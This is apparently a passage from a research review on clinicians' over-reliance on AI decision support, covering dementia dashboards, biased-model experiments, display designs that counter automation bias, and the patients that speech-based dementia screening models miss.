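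### How much stated trust reveals about reliance

An experiment with dermatologists suggests that doctors' stated trust in AI doesn't predict their reliance on it closely enough for a questionnaire to replace observing what they do. Küper and colleagues asked 223 dermatologists to classify skin lesions with the help of AI. According to Barbu, Krjutškov and Uusküla (2026), in *Evaluating Conversational Explainability in Healthcare*, stated trust accounted for at most 24% of the variation in how much the dermatologists relied on the AI.

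If the relationship is linear, 24% of the variance corresponds to a correlation of about 0.49. If both measures also follow a bell curve, then for two dermatologists picked at random, the one who reports more trust will rely more on the software about two times in three, compared with one in two by chance. Trust therefore matters, but a clinic couldn't use a questionnaire to identify which of its physicians follow the software too readily.

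The 24% also doesn't measure calibration. Trust and reliance would be strongly linked if some doctors trusted the software and always followed it while others distrusted it and never did, even though none of them would be telling right outputs from wrong ones. Barbu and colleagues report that over-reliance and under-reliance both occurred at the extremes of trust, as one would expect if some doctors trusted the software too much and others too little, regardless of its output.

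A questionnaire may measure trust in the wrong thing. In a study by Barbu and colleagues, five people with healthcare backgrounds used a language model to ask questions about a separate model that predicted heart disease, and at least one of them confused the two models. A physician who reads a speech-based score with a written explanation could likewise report trust in the "system" because the explanation is clear, even though a different model produced the score. Researchers could reduce this problem by asking about the score and the explanation separately.

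### Clinicians' accuracy with the Cerebra dashboard

Among these studies, the best evidence about decisions in dementia care comes from software that doesn't use speech. *A Multidisciplinary AI Board for Multimodal Dementia Characterization and Risk Assessment* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes Cerebra, which combines health records, doctors' notes and medical images to estimate a patient's risk of being diagnosed with dementia within three years. The clinician sees the risk, the factors behind it, supporting evidence from the record and suggested next steps, and can ask questions in a chat window.

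Three neurologists, one of them still in training, and three primary care physicians each assessed 40 patients, 20 with high risk and 20 with low risk. Each clinician used the dashboard for one set of 20 patients and only the standard clinical information for the other set. Liu and colleagues randomly assigned the clinicians to start with or without the dashboard. Across the six clinicians, this gave 120 assessments of each kind:

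| | Without Cerebra | With Cerebra | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 65.8% | 83.3% | +17.5 points |
| Sensitivity | 58.0% | 87.8% | +29.8 points |
| Specificity | 73.5% | 78.7% | +5.2 points |

Clinicians assessed 100 of 120 patients correctly with the dashboard and 79 without it. Most of the improvement came from recognising more high-risk patients. The gain in specificity is smaller than the standard deviation of either figure, so it may be due to chance. The clinicians also reported more confidence with the dashboard.

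This is a large improvement in real decisions rather than opinions, but it doesn't show whether the clinicians noticed when Cerebra was wrong. Neither measure of reliance can be calculated, because Liu and colleagues don't divide the results by whether Cerebra was right, and each clinician saw each patient only once, so there was no first judgement to compare with a second.

The same 83.3% could come from very different behaviour. Suppose Cerebra was right about 34 of the 40 patients, and three clinicians assessed each patient with the dashboard. That gives 102 assessments with a right output and 18 with a wrong one. These figures are invented:

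| | Correct when Cerebra was right | Correct when Cerebra was wrong | Total correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clinicians follow almost every output | 100 of 102 | 0 of 18 | 100 of 120 |
| Clinicians catch many errors | 90 of 102 | 10 of 18 | 100 of 120 |

In the first row, clinicians catch none of Cerebra's mistakes. In the second, they catch more than half but sometimes reject good advice. A hospital would want to know which to expect, especially if it planned to use Cerebra on patients for whom the software was less accurate. The clinicians' extra confidence is also ambiguous, because it would be dangerous in the cases they got wrong. Liu and colleagues could probably answer part of this question from their existing data by comparing clinicians' accuracy with and without the dashboard, separately for the patients Cerebra got right and those it got wrong.

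The study has other limitations. The clinicians could answer "low", "moderate", "high" or "unable to determine", but the account of the study doesn't explain how the team scored a "moderate" answer. Only six clinicians took part, and all assessed the same 40 patients, so the 240 assessments provide less information than 240 independent ones would. Half the patients were high-risk, whereas about 6% of cases in the main hospital's test data led to a dementia diagnosis within three years. In ordinary use, a much larger share of Cerebra's high-risk results would therefore be false alarms, and clinicians would need to reject more of them.

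The clinicians also rated the dashboard, agreeing in 69.8% of ratings that it helped them understand the patient's risk and in 71.9% that it made the decision easier. The article reports 120 ratings, but its percentages fit a total of 96, so some answers may be missing. A dashboard can make a decision easier by giving clinicians good evidence or by letting them skip looking for it, and the ratings don't show which happened.

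### Applying the results to speech-based screening

The Cerebra results give some reason to hope that software can improve decisions about dementia, including those of primary care physicians, but they don't transfer directly to speech. The clinicians in the Cerebra study were reading medical records, which they do every day, and could compare the estimate with a patient's symptoms, medicines and scans. A speech-based score may depend on a minute of talk and on features that few physicians know how to judge. Feng's participants, for example, found the spectrogram hard to judge. But a physician using a speech test may have the patient present and can ask about problems such as unpaid bills, which nobody in these studies could do.

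Reliance that helps with one model can also do harm with another. Suppose the physician in the 100-patient example keeps the same habits, with a relative AI reliance of 70% and a relative self-reliance of 60%, but uses a model that is right about 60% of patients instead of 80%. A drop of this size is realistic, since several speech models performed much worse on new groups of people than on the recordings used to develop them. If her mistakes and the model's are unrelated, 200 patients would divide like this:

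| At first | Patients | Effect of the output |
|---|---|---|
| Both right | 90 | None |
| Model right, physician wrong | 30 | She corrects 21 mistakes |
| Model wrong, physician right | 60 | She makes 24 new mistakes |
| Both wrong | 20 | None |

She would now be slightly less accurate with the software than without it. To benefit from the weaker model, she would have to trust it less, and she would know to do that only if someone told her how accurate it was for patients like hers. So if developers measure reliance using a model tested on clear research recordings, they can't assume that the result will hold in a noisy clinic or another language.

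The assumption that the physician's mistakes are unrelated to the model's is also optimistic. Ruth's fluent speech, for example, could mislead both. When a low score matches her physician's impression that she is well, he may feel he has a second opinion, although both judgements depend on how well she talks. Relative AI reliance and relative self-reliance leave out such cases because the physician and the model agree from the start. To detect this harm, researchers would have to ask how confident he was before and after seeing the score, and whether he still planned to test her memory.

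## How over-reliance arises and which displays reduce it

Automation bias is the tendency to rely on an automated output instead of weighing the evidence oneself. Researchers first described it in aviation and later in clinical decision support, according to *Augmentation or erosion?* (2026), a review of AI and clinical reasoning. Designers have proposed several displays to counter it, and some have been tested with clinicians in other fields. However, none of the speech-based dementia studies described so far compared clinicians' decisions with and without these displays.

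### How a wrong score becomes a wrong decision

People's judgements tend to shift towards a number they have already seen, which psychologists call anchoring. Suppose Ruth's physician would put her chance of impairment at 40% after hearing that she has paid some bills twice. If he sees the software's score of 8% before she mentions the bills, he might settle on 15% instead. This can happen even if he hasn't decided to trust the software.

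Clinicians can also stop looking for other evidence once they see a score. Hughes-Noehrer, Channer and colleagues (2025), in *Contrasting attitudes towards current and future artificial intelligence applications for computerised interpretation*, interviewed 23 British clinicians about software that reads heart tracings. One worried that if the software drew attention to one thing, "you'd be necessarily neglecting another area". In dementia screening, this danger is greater with low scores, because a high score usually leads to another test, which may correct an error, while a low score gives the physician a reason to stop investigating.

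Time pressure makes both problems worse, because accepting a result is the quickest way to deal with it. An emergency physician in the same interviews said, "I actually want to know less, because we are overwhelmed with so many things."

Clinicians may also take the presence of an explanation as proof that the software is competent. One interviewee said that highlighting part of a heart tracing showed that the system had detected it, which "automatically adds weight to whatever conclusion it draws". But software can highlight the right part of a tracing and still draw the wrong conclusion.

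A good reputation can also lead to over-reliance. In *Healthy skepticism in AI* (Marai, Baaden and colleagues, 2026), one research group recalls clinicians who unconditionally trusted a model's predictions about patients, even though the group knew that some were wrong. The display included a gallery of similar patients to explain each prediction. The clinicians who had helped build the system liked the gallery, but other users ignored it. These are recollections rather than experimental results, but they suggest that the people who most need an explanation may be the least likely to read it.

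### Why speech results may be harder to question

People defer to an algorithm more when its output is harder to check, according to *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* (2026), a review of medical education. This is a concern for speech-based screening because a physician may receive a score without having heard the recording, especially if the patient took the test at home. A radiologist who doubts a result can look at the scan again, but a physician who plays the recording still can't hear features such as embeddings or spectral coefficients.

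Explanations such as "reduced referential cohesion" sound expert, but few primary care physicians could say whether they are true of a particular transcript. These physicians are therefore more likely to take an explanation as proof that the system is competent. The review also reports that non-specialists and junior trainees agree with wrong outputs more often than other clinicians do, and most physicians who would use a speech test are not dementia specialists.

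The risk of anchoring depends on when the score arrives. A report sent before the appointment may be the first thing the physician learns about the patient's cognition, whereas an alert during the visit appears after she has begun to form an impression. But the alert leaves her less time to look for other evidence.

A physician seeing a patient can still ask questions or give a memory test, even if she doesn't understand the score. The danger is that she will skip these checks because the score is low.

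### Jabbour and colleagues' biased models

The best-known experiment on explanations and wrong advice is *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients* (Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues, *JAMA*, December 2023). It tested 457 hospital physicians, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in 13 American states. They read descriptions of patients with acute respiratory failure, including symptoms, laboratory results and chest X-rays, and judged how likely pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease was to be a cause in each case.

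The participants assessed two patients without AI and six with it. A standard model made the predictions for three of the six, and a model that the researchers had deliberately biased made them for the other three. One biased model gave a high probability of pneumonia to anyone aged 80 or over. About half the participants also saw a heat map showing which parts of the X-ray the model had used.

Without AI, the participants' accuracy was 73.0%. The reported changes from that baseline give these figures:

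| | Prediction only | Prediction with heat map |
|---|---|---|
| Standard model | 75.9% | 77.4% |
| Biased model | 61.7% | 63.9% |

The biased predictions lowered accuracy by 11.3 percentage points, and the heat maps recovered only 2.3 of those points (confidence interval −2.7 to 7.2). The heat maps may therefore have made no difference, and even a gain of 7.2 points would not have made up the full loss.

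Malcom and Smith report in *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* that the heat maps highlighted irrelevant information, such as low bone density in patients over 80. Clinicians could have noticed that bone density is a poor indicator of pneumonia, but most apparently did not. Faithful explanations can therefore fail to protect patients if clinicians don't recognise the problem they reveal. A highlighted spectrogram would probably be even harder to question.

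On these results, a small share of bad advice could cancel the benefit of good advice. If participants saw only the predictions, the standard model's gain of 2.9 points would disappear once about one result in five came from the biased model. If they also saw heat maps, the benefit would disappear at about one in three.

### Later experiments with wrong advice

Experience helps clinicians resist wrong advice, but only partly. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions from what they believed was a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, so that the radiologists would trust the system, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

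| Radiologists' experience | Correct ratings with a right suggestion | Correct ratings with a wrong suggestion |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

These drops are larger than the harm from wrong suggestions alone, because the right suggestions probably raised some of the figures in the middle column. Still, when the suggestion was wrong, even the very experienced radiologists were wrong more often than right. A clinic could easily repeat the first part of this experiment by accident if a speech test happened to be right about the first ten patients.

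Training in AI doesn't reliably prevent over-reliance. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (2025) describes an experiment with 44 physicians in Pakistan who had completed a 20-hour course that included how to evaluate AI output critically. The physicians had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. For half of the physicians, the researchers had inserted errors into the recommendations for three cases. About 70% of participants consulted ChatGPT, according to NEJM Clinician.

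Physicians who received error-free recommendations scored 84.9% on diagnostic reasoning, compared with 73.3% for those who received some flawed ones. After adjustment, the difference was 14.0 points. These averages apparently cover all six cases. If so, and if the errors lowered scores only in the three cases that contained them, the loss in those cases was about 28 points. Every participant had taken the course, so the trial doesn't show whether untrained physicians would have done worse. The trial also had no group without ChatGPT, so it doesn't show whether the flawed advice was worse than none.

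The form of the advice may matter too. In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* (Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues, 2026), 101 American radiologists each diagnosed 20 patients from a short description and one or two scans. A control group had no AI. The others saw GPT-4's answer in one of three forms: a single diagnosis with little or no explanation, a list of the five most likely diagnoses with a short justification for each, or one diagnosis with step-by-step reasoning.

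| | Single diagnosis | List of five | Step-by-step reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average length | 63 words | 209 words | 189 words |
| GPT-4's own accuracy (first answer) | 75% | 65% | 80% |
| Radiologists' gain over the control group | 5.0 points | 2.5 points | 12.2 points |
| Agreed with GPT-4 when it was right | 81–90% | 75–88% | 91–94% |
| Agreed with GPT-4 when it was wrong | 25–31% | 63–80% | 30% |

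The ranges depend on whether the explanation was also right. Only the gain from step-by-step reasoning was statistically significant.

Spitzer and colleagues conclude that the reasoning helped radiologists catch errors. In the last row, radiologists who saw the reasoning rejected wrong answers more often than those who saw the list, but about as often as those who saw a single diagnosis with almost no explanation. GPT-4 was also right more often when it reasoned step by step, which would have helped anyone who followed it. The step-by-step format still had an advantage after the team adjusted statistically for GPT-4's correctness. But when they kept only the patients for whom GPT-4 was right in all three formats or wrong in all three, the reasoning no longer had a significant effect. Accuracy among those patients was 94.0% with the reasoning and 95.8% with the list.

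The evidence that a list increases over-reliance is stronger, though imperfect. GPT-4's first answer was wrong for seven patients in the list format and for four with step-by-step reasoning, so the comparison partly involves different patients. Some radiologists may also have reached the same wrong diagnosis by themselves. But these problems are unlikely to fully explain a gap of more than 30 points. Spitzer and colleagues suggest that a list of five diagnoses looks complete, so readers stop considering others.

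Radiologists in all three groups rated the AI as similarly helpful despite these differences. A developer who asked only for their opinions would not have learned that radiologists shown one format agreed with the AI's wrong answers much more often.

### Recording a judgement before seeing the score

Cognitive forcing makes users commit to an answer before seeing the software's. In speech-based screening, the software could display the question "Do you plan to test this patient's memory?" and show the score only after the physician answered. Ruth's physician had meant to book a longer test, so he would have answered yes. To follow the low score, he would then have had to reverse a recorded decision instead of just dropping a half-formed plan.

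The main evidence against asking physicians for a judgement before showing them the software's result comes from research cited by Spitzer and colleagues. In that research, diagnostic suggestions improved accuracy when physicians received them before forming their first hypotheses, but made little difference afterwards. If the same holds for speech tests, asking for a judgement first would reduce over-reliance partly by making physicians ignore the software, including when it is right.

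AI advice can still help after clinicians have made their own judgement. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* (2026), a systematic review, describes a study in which 35 neurosurgeons read 25 brain scans without AI, then with a prediction, and then with a prediction and highlighting. Their accuracy rose from 82.5% to 87.7% with the prediction, and to 88.5% with highlighting added, which was not a significant further gain. Some of the first improvement may have come from seeing the same scans again. No group saw the prediction first, so the study can't show whether making a judgement before seeing the AI's prediction protects against its errors.

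When software listens in the background, the question about memory testing would have to appear for every patient whose speech is analysed. If it appeared only for flagged patients, physicians would soon learn that the question itself was the alert. At 20 seconds each, answering it for 1,000 patients would take physicians about five and a half hours. That is small compared with the time needed for memory tests, but physicians who answer the same question all day may start clicking without thinking.

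### Showing uncertainty or withholding the score

A display can warn physicians about particular results by showing how reliable each one is. The strongest recent evidence comes from *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* (2026), a randomised trial with 72 physicians trained in AI. They assessed six written cases and could consult ChatGPT-5.1's recommendations, which contained deliberate errors in three of the cases. The control group saw only the recommendations. The other group also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a benchmark and, for each case, an accuracy rating with a red, amber or green light. This rating was the average of ratings by three language models from different families.

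Physicians who saw these additions scored 7.6 percentage points higher (confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9). The score measures the quality of their reasoning, not their stated trust. The researchers tested the two additions together, so the benefit could have come from either. The score also apparently combines cases with right and wrong recommendations, so it doesn't show whether some physicians became too suspicious of good advice.

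The traffic light may have been tested on easy errors, because researchers inserted them on purpose and other language models could probably spot them more easily than the mistakes a model makes by itself. Speech models would be poor checks on one another if they were trained on the same ADReSS recordings. They might all give Ruth a low score because she describes the picture well, and the reliability light would then be green even though the result was wrong.

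Using colours to show reliability would create another problem in speech-based screening, because developers such as Lima and colleagues already use green for low risk. A green light for reliability next to a red band for risk could be confusing. Words would be safer, for example "Low score. Reliability: poor, because the recording has 11 seconds of usable speech."

Software can go further and give no score at all when the recording is too short or noisy, or when the patient speaks a language the developers did not test. The physician then has no score to anchor on. The patient would need another recording or a different test, and this burden would fall most heavily on patients with quiet voices or less common languages. Withholding scores also helps only when the software can detect signs that a score may be wrong. Ruth's recording was clear and her speech was fluent, so neither check would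 have withheld her low score.

### Plain language in place of SHAP charts

Clinicians often like SHAP charts once someone has explained them. In *Prescribing a dose of transparency* (2026), an interview study with cardiovascular professionals, many participants praised the bars and colours, but one said, "I don't know what a SHAP value is." Another was pleased that the top feature matched what they "would have guessed at first glance". A chart that confirms a clinician's first guess may increase trust without giving a new reason for it. Participants also asked for normal ranges beside the values, which would help them judge the patient as well as the model.

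The most direct evidence on replacing these charts comes from Barbu and colleagues' study of 63 surgeons and physicians deciding how much blood to prepare before operations. Explanations written for clinicians produced higher acceptance, trust and usability scores than raw SHAP charts. This is good evidence that clinicians prefer plain explanations and are more willing to accept advice accompanied by them. However, greater acceptance is an improvement only when the advice is right. If a speech model gave Ruth a low score, a clearer explanation could make her physician more likely to cancel her memory test.

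Other studies of explanations have the same gap. In *Lightweight and interpretable edge intelligence AI with intrusion detection* (2026), 11 of 12 cardiologists agreed that reports combining SHAP with text from a language model increased their trust in a heart-rhythm model, but the survey did not test their decisions. *Explainable AI decision support improves accuracy during telehealth strep throat screening* (2024) did measure accuracy, but all the advice was correct. In *Assessing the communication gap between AI models and healthcare professionals* (2023), explanations made no significant difference to understanding, satisfaction or stated trust. Participants with less expertise found the tool more helpful even without explanations.

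One test, *Explaining graph convolutional network predictions for clinicians* (2024), involved dementia but not speech. Participants diagnosed five people from a set of measurements, then judged a model's prediction for each person and the reasons given for it. They got 43 of 55 diagnoses right, and most of their mistakes concerned people with MCI. All five predictions were correct, but participants judged the prediction wrong in 15% of responses and accepted it but rejected the reasons in another 14%. Some under-reliance therefore remained despite the explanations, and the study could not detect over-reliance because it included no incorrect predictions.

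For a speech result, a plain explanation could read (with invented figures): "The patient paused for 30% of the recording. Most people her age pause for 15 to 35%. Play the longest pause." The physician would see that the amount of pausing was typical for her age, which a bar of "+0.20" would not show. Researchers could test this wording against the bar by giving clinicians both right and wrong scores and counting how often each display led them to change a correct decision.

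### Chat or dashboard

A chat window lets a physician ask why a score is high instead of searching for the right chart. Barbu and colleagues compared a chat window with charts in a heart disease study, using the same model and explanation methods for both. They recruited ten people with healthcare backgrounds but excluded five whose answers showed signs of AI assistance or other misconduct. The remaining five included students and a practising clinician.

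The chat had a median advantage of two points on a five-point scale for ease of use, clarity and understanding. Median trust was the same for both. The participant with the most clinical experience rated the two equally on everything.

Performance with the chat and the dashboard differed most clearly on a question about which feature had contributed most to one patient's prediction. Four of the five answered correctly with the chat, but with the dashboard all five named the feature that mattered most across all patients, which the dashboard showed beside the individual result. A developer could prevent this mistake on a speech dashboard by leaving group-level charts off the screen for individual patients.

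The chat's design sensibly prevented its language model from altering the figures. The model chose which calculation to run, but the software displayed the result in a fixed template without passing it to the model. Fluent text can still make the whole system seem more reliable than it is. One participant confused the chatbot with the prediction model, so a chat about a speech result should name the two separately, for example "The speech model produced this score. This assistant only retrieves the details."

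Nobody in the study had to decide whether to accept a prediction, so the study provides no evidence about over-reliance. A chat also takes time to use, and a physician who already believes a low score has little reason to ask it questions.

### Showing evidence for and against

Some researchers think that software should present the evidence for and against each possibility instead of recommending an answer, an approach called evaluative AI. In principle, this counters the tendency to stop searching, because the contrary evidence is already on the screen. Spitzer and colleagues' list of five diagnoses gave a short justification for each diagnosis rather than reasons for and against it. Its poor results are a reason for caution about lists, but they do not settle whether showing contrary evidence works.

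The closest evidence comes from non-clinicians. In *Show me the evidence*, Warren, Shklovski and colleagues (2026) asked 208 online workers to judge an AI fact-checker's verdicts on eight claims each. For each claim, participants could use the verdict or decide that more research was needed. They could also open the two documents the AI had based its verdict on. Participants found these documents the most useful information, whether the AI was right or wrong. They used the documents less when they also had a written explanation, and those who trusted the AI more tended to rely on its explanations instead.

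This suggests putting the recording and transcript above any written explanation. They should also be easy to open, since people clicked on an AI's sources only 22–28% of the time in an earlier study that Warren and colleagues mention. A picture description lasts about a minute, roughly as long as it takes to read an average step-by-step explanation from GPT-4 (189 words). A physician with time for only one would often learn more from listening to the recording.

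An invented display for Ruth might look like this:

> **Suggests impairment:** two long pauses (play 0:14, play 0:31)
> **Suggests no impairment:** names the boy, the stool, the cookies and the overflowing sink
> **Not tested:** memory for recent events, managing money

The last line would matter most to Ruth, because her physician would learn from it that the test did not examine the problem she came with. It also doesn't depend on a language model's interpretation of her speech. The first two lines are less certain to help. Software can find something to put on both lines for almost anyone, so a physician might regard every result as inconclusive and ignore the test. To find out whether that happens, researchers would need to measure how often clinicians using this display reject correct high scores as well as wrong low ones.

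### Warnings and training

An on-screen warning that AI can make mistakes is easy to add, but it is unlikely to work better than training. The physicians in the 2025 trial had taken a course on AI, and flawed advice still lowered their scores.

General warnings can also cause under-reliance. The physician in the earlier invented example disagreed with a model about 35 patients. The model was right about 20 of them and wrong about 15. Suppose a warning makes her 20 percentage points less likely to switch to the model's answer, whether it is right or wrong. She will avoid three new mistakes but miss four corrections, so her accuracy will fall slightly. With the weaker model, which was right in 30 disagreements and wrong in 60, the same warning would prevent 12 mistakes but make her miss six corrections. Whether a general warning helps therefore depends on the model's accuracy, which the warning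 does not state.

Showing physicians examples of the software's mistakes may be more effective, since it counteracts the kind of error-free start that Dratsch and colleagues gave their radiologists. But people often avoid an algorithm after seeing it make a mistake, even when it outperforms them, so training should include correct results as well as errors, in roughly the proportions that physicians will meet in practice. Marai and colleagues mention the research on this avoidance and a possible remedy: people are more willing to use an imperfect algorithm if they can adjust its output slightly. Some medical schools have begun to teach the subject with practical exercises. *Diagnostic reasoning with and without AI* (2026) describes a pilot in which second-year students had a lecture on AI's limitations and then used a web application with a chatbot.

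For speech-based screening, the most useful warning would describe a known weakness and how to respond to it, such as "This test can miss people who speak fluently but have memory problems. If the patient or family reports such problems, test memory whatever the score." This warning takes a few seconds to read and would have applied to Ruth. Because it concerns only low scores, it gives physicians no reason to dismiss a high one.

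## Patients the model misses

A false negative is a negative result for someone who is impaired. When software analyses speech during a visit and shows an alert only for high scores, nothing appears on the screen after a false negative, and the patient may never learn that the software analysed her speech.

### How a missed case goes unnoticed

Suppose Ruth's physician uses software like the system that Colonel and colleagues tested on ordinary clinic visits. According to *Acoustic Analysis of Primary Care Patient-provider Conversations to Screen for Cognitive Impairment*, the preprint of that study, the system cuts each recording into 30-second segments, scores every segment and combines the scores, for example by averaging them. Ruth's visit lasts half an hour and yields 59 segments. In five of them she hesitates over her unpaid bills, and each scores 0.80. In the other 54 she chats about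 her garden, and each scores 0.32. (These scores are invented.)

1. The software averages the segments, which gives Ruth a score of 0.36.
2. The threshold is 0.39, which the team used for recordings with the noise reduced, so no alert appears.
3. The physician's screen looks the same as it would if the microphone had failed.
4. He has no score to compare with what he knows about the bills, and no explanation to check.
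5. The next clinician to open Ruth's record finds nothing that suggests a problem with her memory.

Colonel and colleagues also tried giving extra weight to the highest-scoring segment. That would have raised Ruth's score, but it would also raise the score of a healthy patient who had one odd half-minute.

Physicians also find out about false alarms much sooner than about missed cases. If a physician gives every flagged patient a cognitive test, she discovers each false alarm within minutes. A missed case may be diagnosed years later, perhaps at another clinic. Since most of her alerts would be wrong, she could easily conclude that the software is too sensitive and ask for a higher threshold, which would make it miss more people.

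### Recordings of ordinary primary care visits

The study's participants were English-speaking patients aged 55 or older with no recorded diagnosis of MCI or dementia. They wore a small microphone during a scheduled visit and took the Montreal Cognitive Assessment (MoCA) afterwards. Colonel and colleagues developed the model on 787 patients in New York, 20.7% of whom counted as impaired, and tested it on 179 in Chicago. EMJ's *Acoustic Analysis Shows Promise for Cognitive Impairment Screening* gives the same total of 966 patients for the version published in *JAMA Neurology*.

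These patients resemble the people a screening programme would reach much more closely than the speakers in ADReSS do, but two features of the study make missed cases hard to count. The team telephoned 2,894 people in New York, and the 60% who declined to take part may have had a different rate of impairment. The team also defined impairment using the MoCA, which is itself a screening test, and counted patients as impaired if they scored at least one standard deviation below the average for their age and education. If scores follow a bell curve, about 16% of the comparison population would score that low, so some of the "impaired" patients may have had no illness for the software to find.

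The team prepared the audio in three ways and chose a threshold for each:

| Audio | Sensitivity, New York | Sensitivity, Chicago | Specificity, New York | Specificity, Chicago |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untreated | 82.1% | 51.7% | 52.4% | 72.6% |
| Noise reduced | 83.4% | 68.2% | 44.4% | 63.6% |
| Patient's voice isolated | 83.9% | 49.4% | 50.6% | 73.6% |

News reports gave a sensitivity of 68.2%, the best of the three Chicago results. With the other two kinds of audio, the software missed about half of the impaired patients. The 68.2% is also uncertain because only about 34 of the Chicago patients were impaired, which makes the result compatible with a true sensitivity from about 51% to 81%.

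After noise reduction, the AUC was 0.727 in both cities, but the model missed 32% of impaired patients in Chicago, compared with 17% in New York. A clinic that checked only the AUC would not notice this difference, because the AUC measures how well the model ranks patients, not how many impaired patients fall below the threshold.

In Chicago, 30.4% of flagged patients were impaired, whichever of the three kinds of audio was used. Colonel and colleagues had aimed for about 30%, but the identical results suggest they may have adjusted the thresholds using the Chicago patients. If so, accuracy at a third site could be worse.

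### False reassurance compared with having no test

In research cited by the preprint, primary care clinicians who relied on history-taking and physical examination missed up to 76% of impaired patients. The table uses that figure and the Chicago sensitivity. Its calculations assume that physicians and the software miss patients independently, and that every alert leads to a test that finds the impairment.

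| For every 100 impaired patients | Found | Missed |
|---|---|---|
| No software | 24 | 76 |
| Software, and the physician stays alert after a negative result | 76 | 24 |
| Software, and the physician stops looking after a negative result | 68 | 32 |

Even in the last row, the software helps impaired patients as a group. But without it, physicians would have found the problem in about eight of the 32 missed patients, including Ruth, whose physician had meant to book a longer test.

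After a low score on the speech test, Ruth, her daughter and her physician may all treat the question of her memory as settled, when it would have stayed open without the test. The score is weak evidence. In Chicago, 32% of impaired patients and 64% of unimpaired patients had negative results, so a negative result halves the odds of impairment. If the physician put Ruth's chance of impairment at 40% after hearing about the bills, a negative result would lower it to 25% (from odds of 2:3 to 1:3). That is still high enough to justify testing her memory, but automation bias could lead him to treat the chance as much lower.

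### People with mild cognitive impairment

Researchers have trained and tested few models on people with mild cognitive impairment (MCI), the most important group for screening to identify. In the thirteen studies that Shankar and colleagues reviewed, only 178 participants had MCI, compared with 821 who had Alzheimer's disease and 1,245 who were unimpaired. A model trained on few examples of a group can perform well overall but miss almost everyone in that group.

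Han, Lam and colleagues (2025), in *A large language model based data generation framework*, tried to correct this by generating additional training examples with a language model. Shankar and colleagues report that sensitivity rose from 4% to 42% on recordings from the Pitt Corpus, so the improved model still missed 58% of the people it was meant to detect. The F1 score rose from 4% to 35%. If the sensitivity and F1 figures both describe MCI detection, only about three in ten of the people the improved model labelled as having MCI had it.

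*The Voice of Equity* (Haghbin, Rashidi and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar problem in a much larger collection of recordings, from the 2,058 speakers the team had used to study written explanations. It tested two models, SpeechCARE and a newer one built on Whisper. Among people over 80 with MCI, SpeechCARE correctly identified 12.2% and the newer model 14.4%. These figures don't show how many of the others got a negative result, because the models may have labeled some of them as having Alzheimer's disease, which would still lead to a full assessment.

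After the team added altered copies of older people's recordings to the training data, the models identified 32.2% and 28.9%. All four percentages are consistent with testing 18 people five times, so each model went from identifying two or three people to identifying five or six. These numbers are too small to predict the benefit in a clinic.

### Age, language and education

Haghbin and colleagues also compared accuracy between groups of speakers. They used the true positive rate, which appears to be the percentage of people the model labelled correctly in each diagnostic category (unimpaired, MCI and Alzheimer's disease), averaged across the three. Guessing at random would give about 33%.

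| Group | True positive rate, both models |
|---|---|
| Younger speakers | About 77–83% |
| Over 80 | About 46% |
| English speakers | About 57–62% |
| Spanish speakers | About 45–48% |
| People with graduate degrees | About 44–46% |

People over 80 made up 35% of the collection, so a shortage of older speakers doesn't explain the low figure for this group. Haghbin and colleagues suggest that one of the networks in SpeechCARE is sensitive to changes of normal ageing, such as slower and less regular speech. But the newer model doesn't use that network, and it did no better for this group.

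The team had more success when they changed the training, giving more weight to uncommon combinations of age group and diagnosis and adding recordings in which software had changed the speaker's voice but kept the words. SpeechCARE's true positive rate for people over 80 rose from 46% to 61%, and its false positive rate fell slightly, but the true positive rate for Spanish speakers remained at about 43%.

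The difference between English and Spanish speakers may have little to do with language. In more than 90% of the Spanish recordings, people read sentences aloud, whereas many of the English speakers described pictures. Reading aloud doesn't show how well someone chooses words, because the words are already on the page. Speech recognition was also worse in Spanish, with a word error rate of 35% compared with 13% in English.

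Earlier studies of Spanish speakers give mixed results. Ambrosini, Giangregorio and colleagues (2024) tested models in Italian and Spanish in *Automatic Spontaneous Speech Analysis for the Detection of Cognitive Functional Decline*. According to Shankar and colleagues, performance was 80–86% in Italian and lower in Spanish. But *A novel speech analysis algorithm to detect cognitive impairment*, a study of older Spanish speakers, concludes that its algorithm detects both early decline and clear dementia well. Speech analysis can evidently work in Spanish, but a clinic can't assume that a model tested mainly in English will work for Spanish speakers.

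The Mandarin results show how a breakdown by language can mislead. Every Mandarin speaker in the collection had MCI, so both models learned to label nearly all Mandarin speakers as having it. Their sensitivity for Mandarin was close to 100%, the highest for any language, but they could not tell impaired from unimpaired speakers. The word error rate for Mandarin was 86%. After the team retrained the models on a more balanced Mandarin collection, both had an F1 score of about 83% on a test group of only 19 people.

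The result for people with graduate degrees is surprising, since developers might expect more errors for people with little schooling. A rich vocabulary could explain the result by hiding early decline, but Haghbin and colleagues point to the small number of speakers with graduate degrees. Education data were also missing for 35% of speakers, so the team estimated them from age, gender and language.

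Accents may also cause the software to miss cases, even among people speaking the same language. The New York study excluded 208 people who could not complete the eligibility questions in English. The team asked the remaining patients how well they spoke English and where they were born. Researchers could use those answers to compare how often the software misses cases among people with different accents.

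### Spared language, depression, hearing loss and fatigue

Some people with cognitive impairment still speak well. The MoCA tests memory, attention, drawing, planning and orientation as well as language, so a patient can lose many points without any change in her speech. The model for clinic visits also doesn't analyze the words people use. If Ruth asked the same question three times in an ordinary voice, the repetition would probably not affect the model's output, though her physician might notice it.

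Other conditions can change speech without impairing cognition. The systematic review *Speech analysis for detecting depression in older adults* describes a study in which older adults wore a microphone throughout the day, and those with depression spoke substantially less than the others. In another study, a model used the sound of telephone calls to distinguish people with depression from those without it, with an AUC of 0.76, though only four of the 32 participants were depressed. If software can detect depression from a voice, a dementia model may respond to the same changes.

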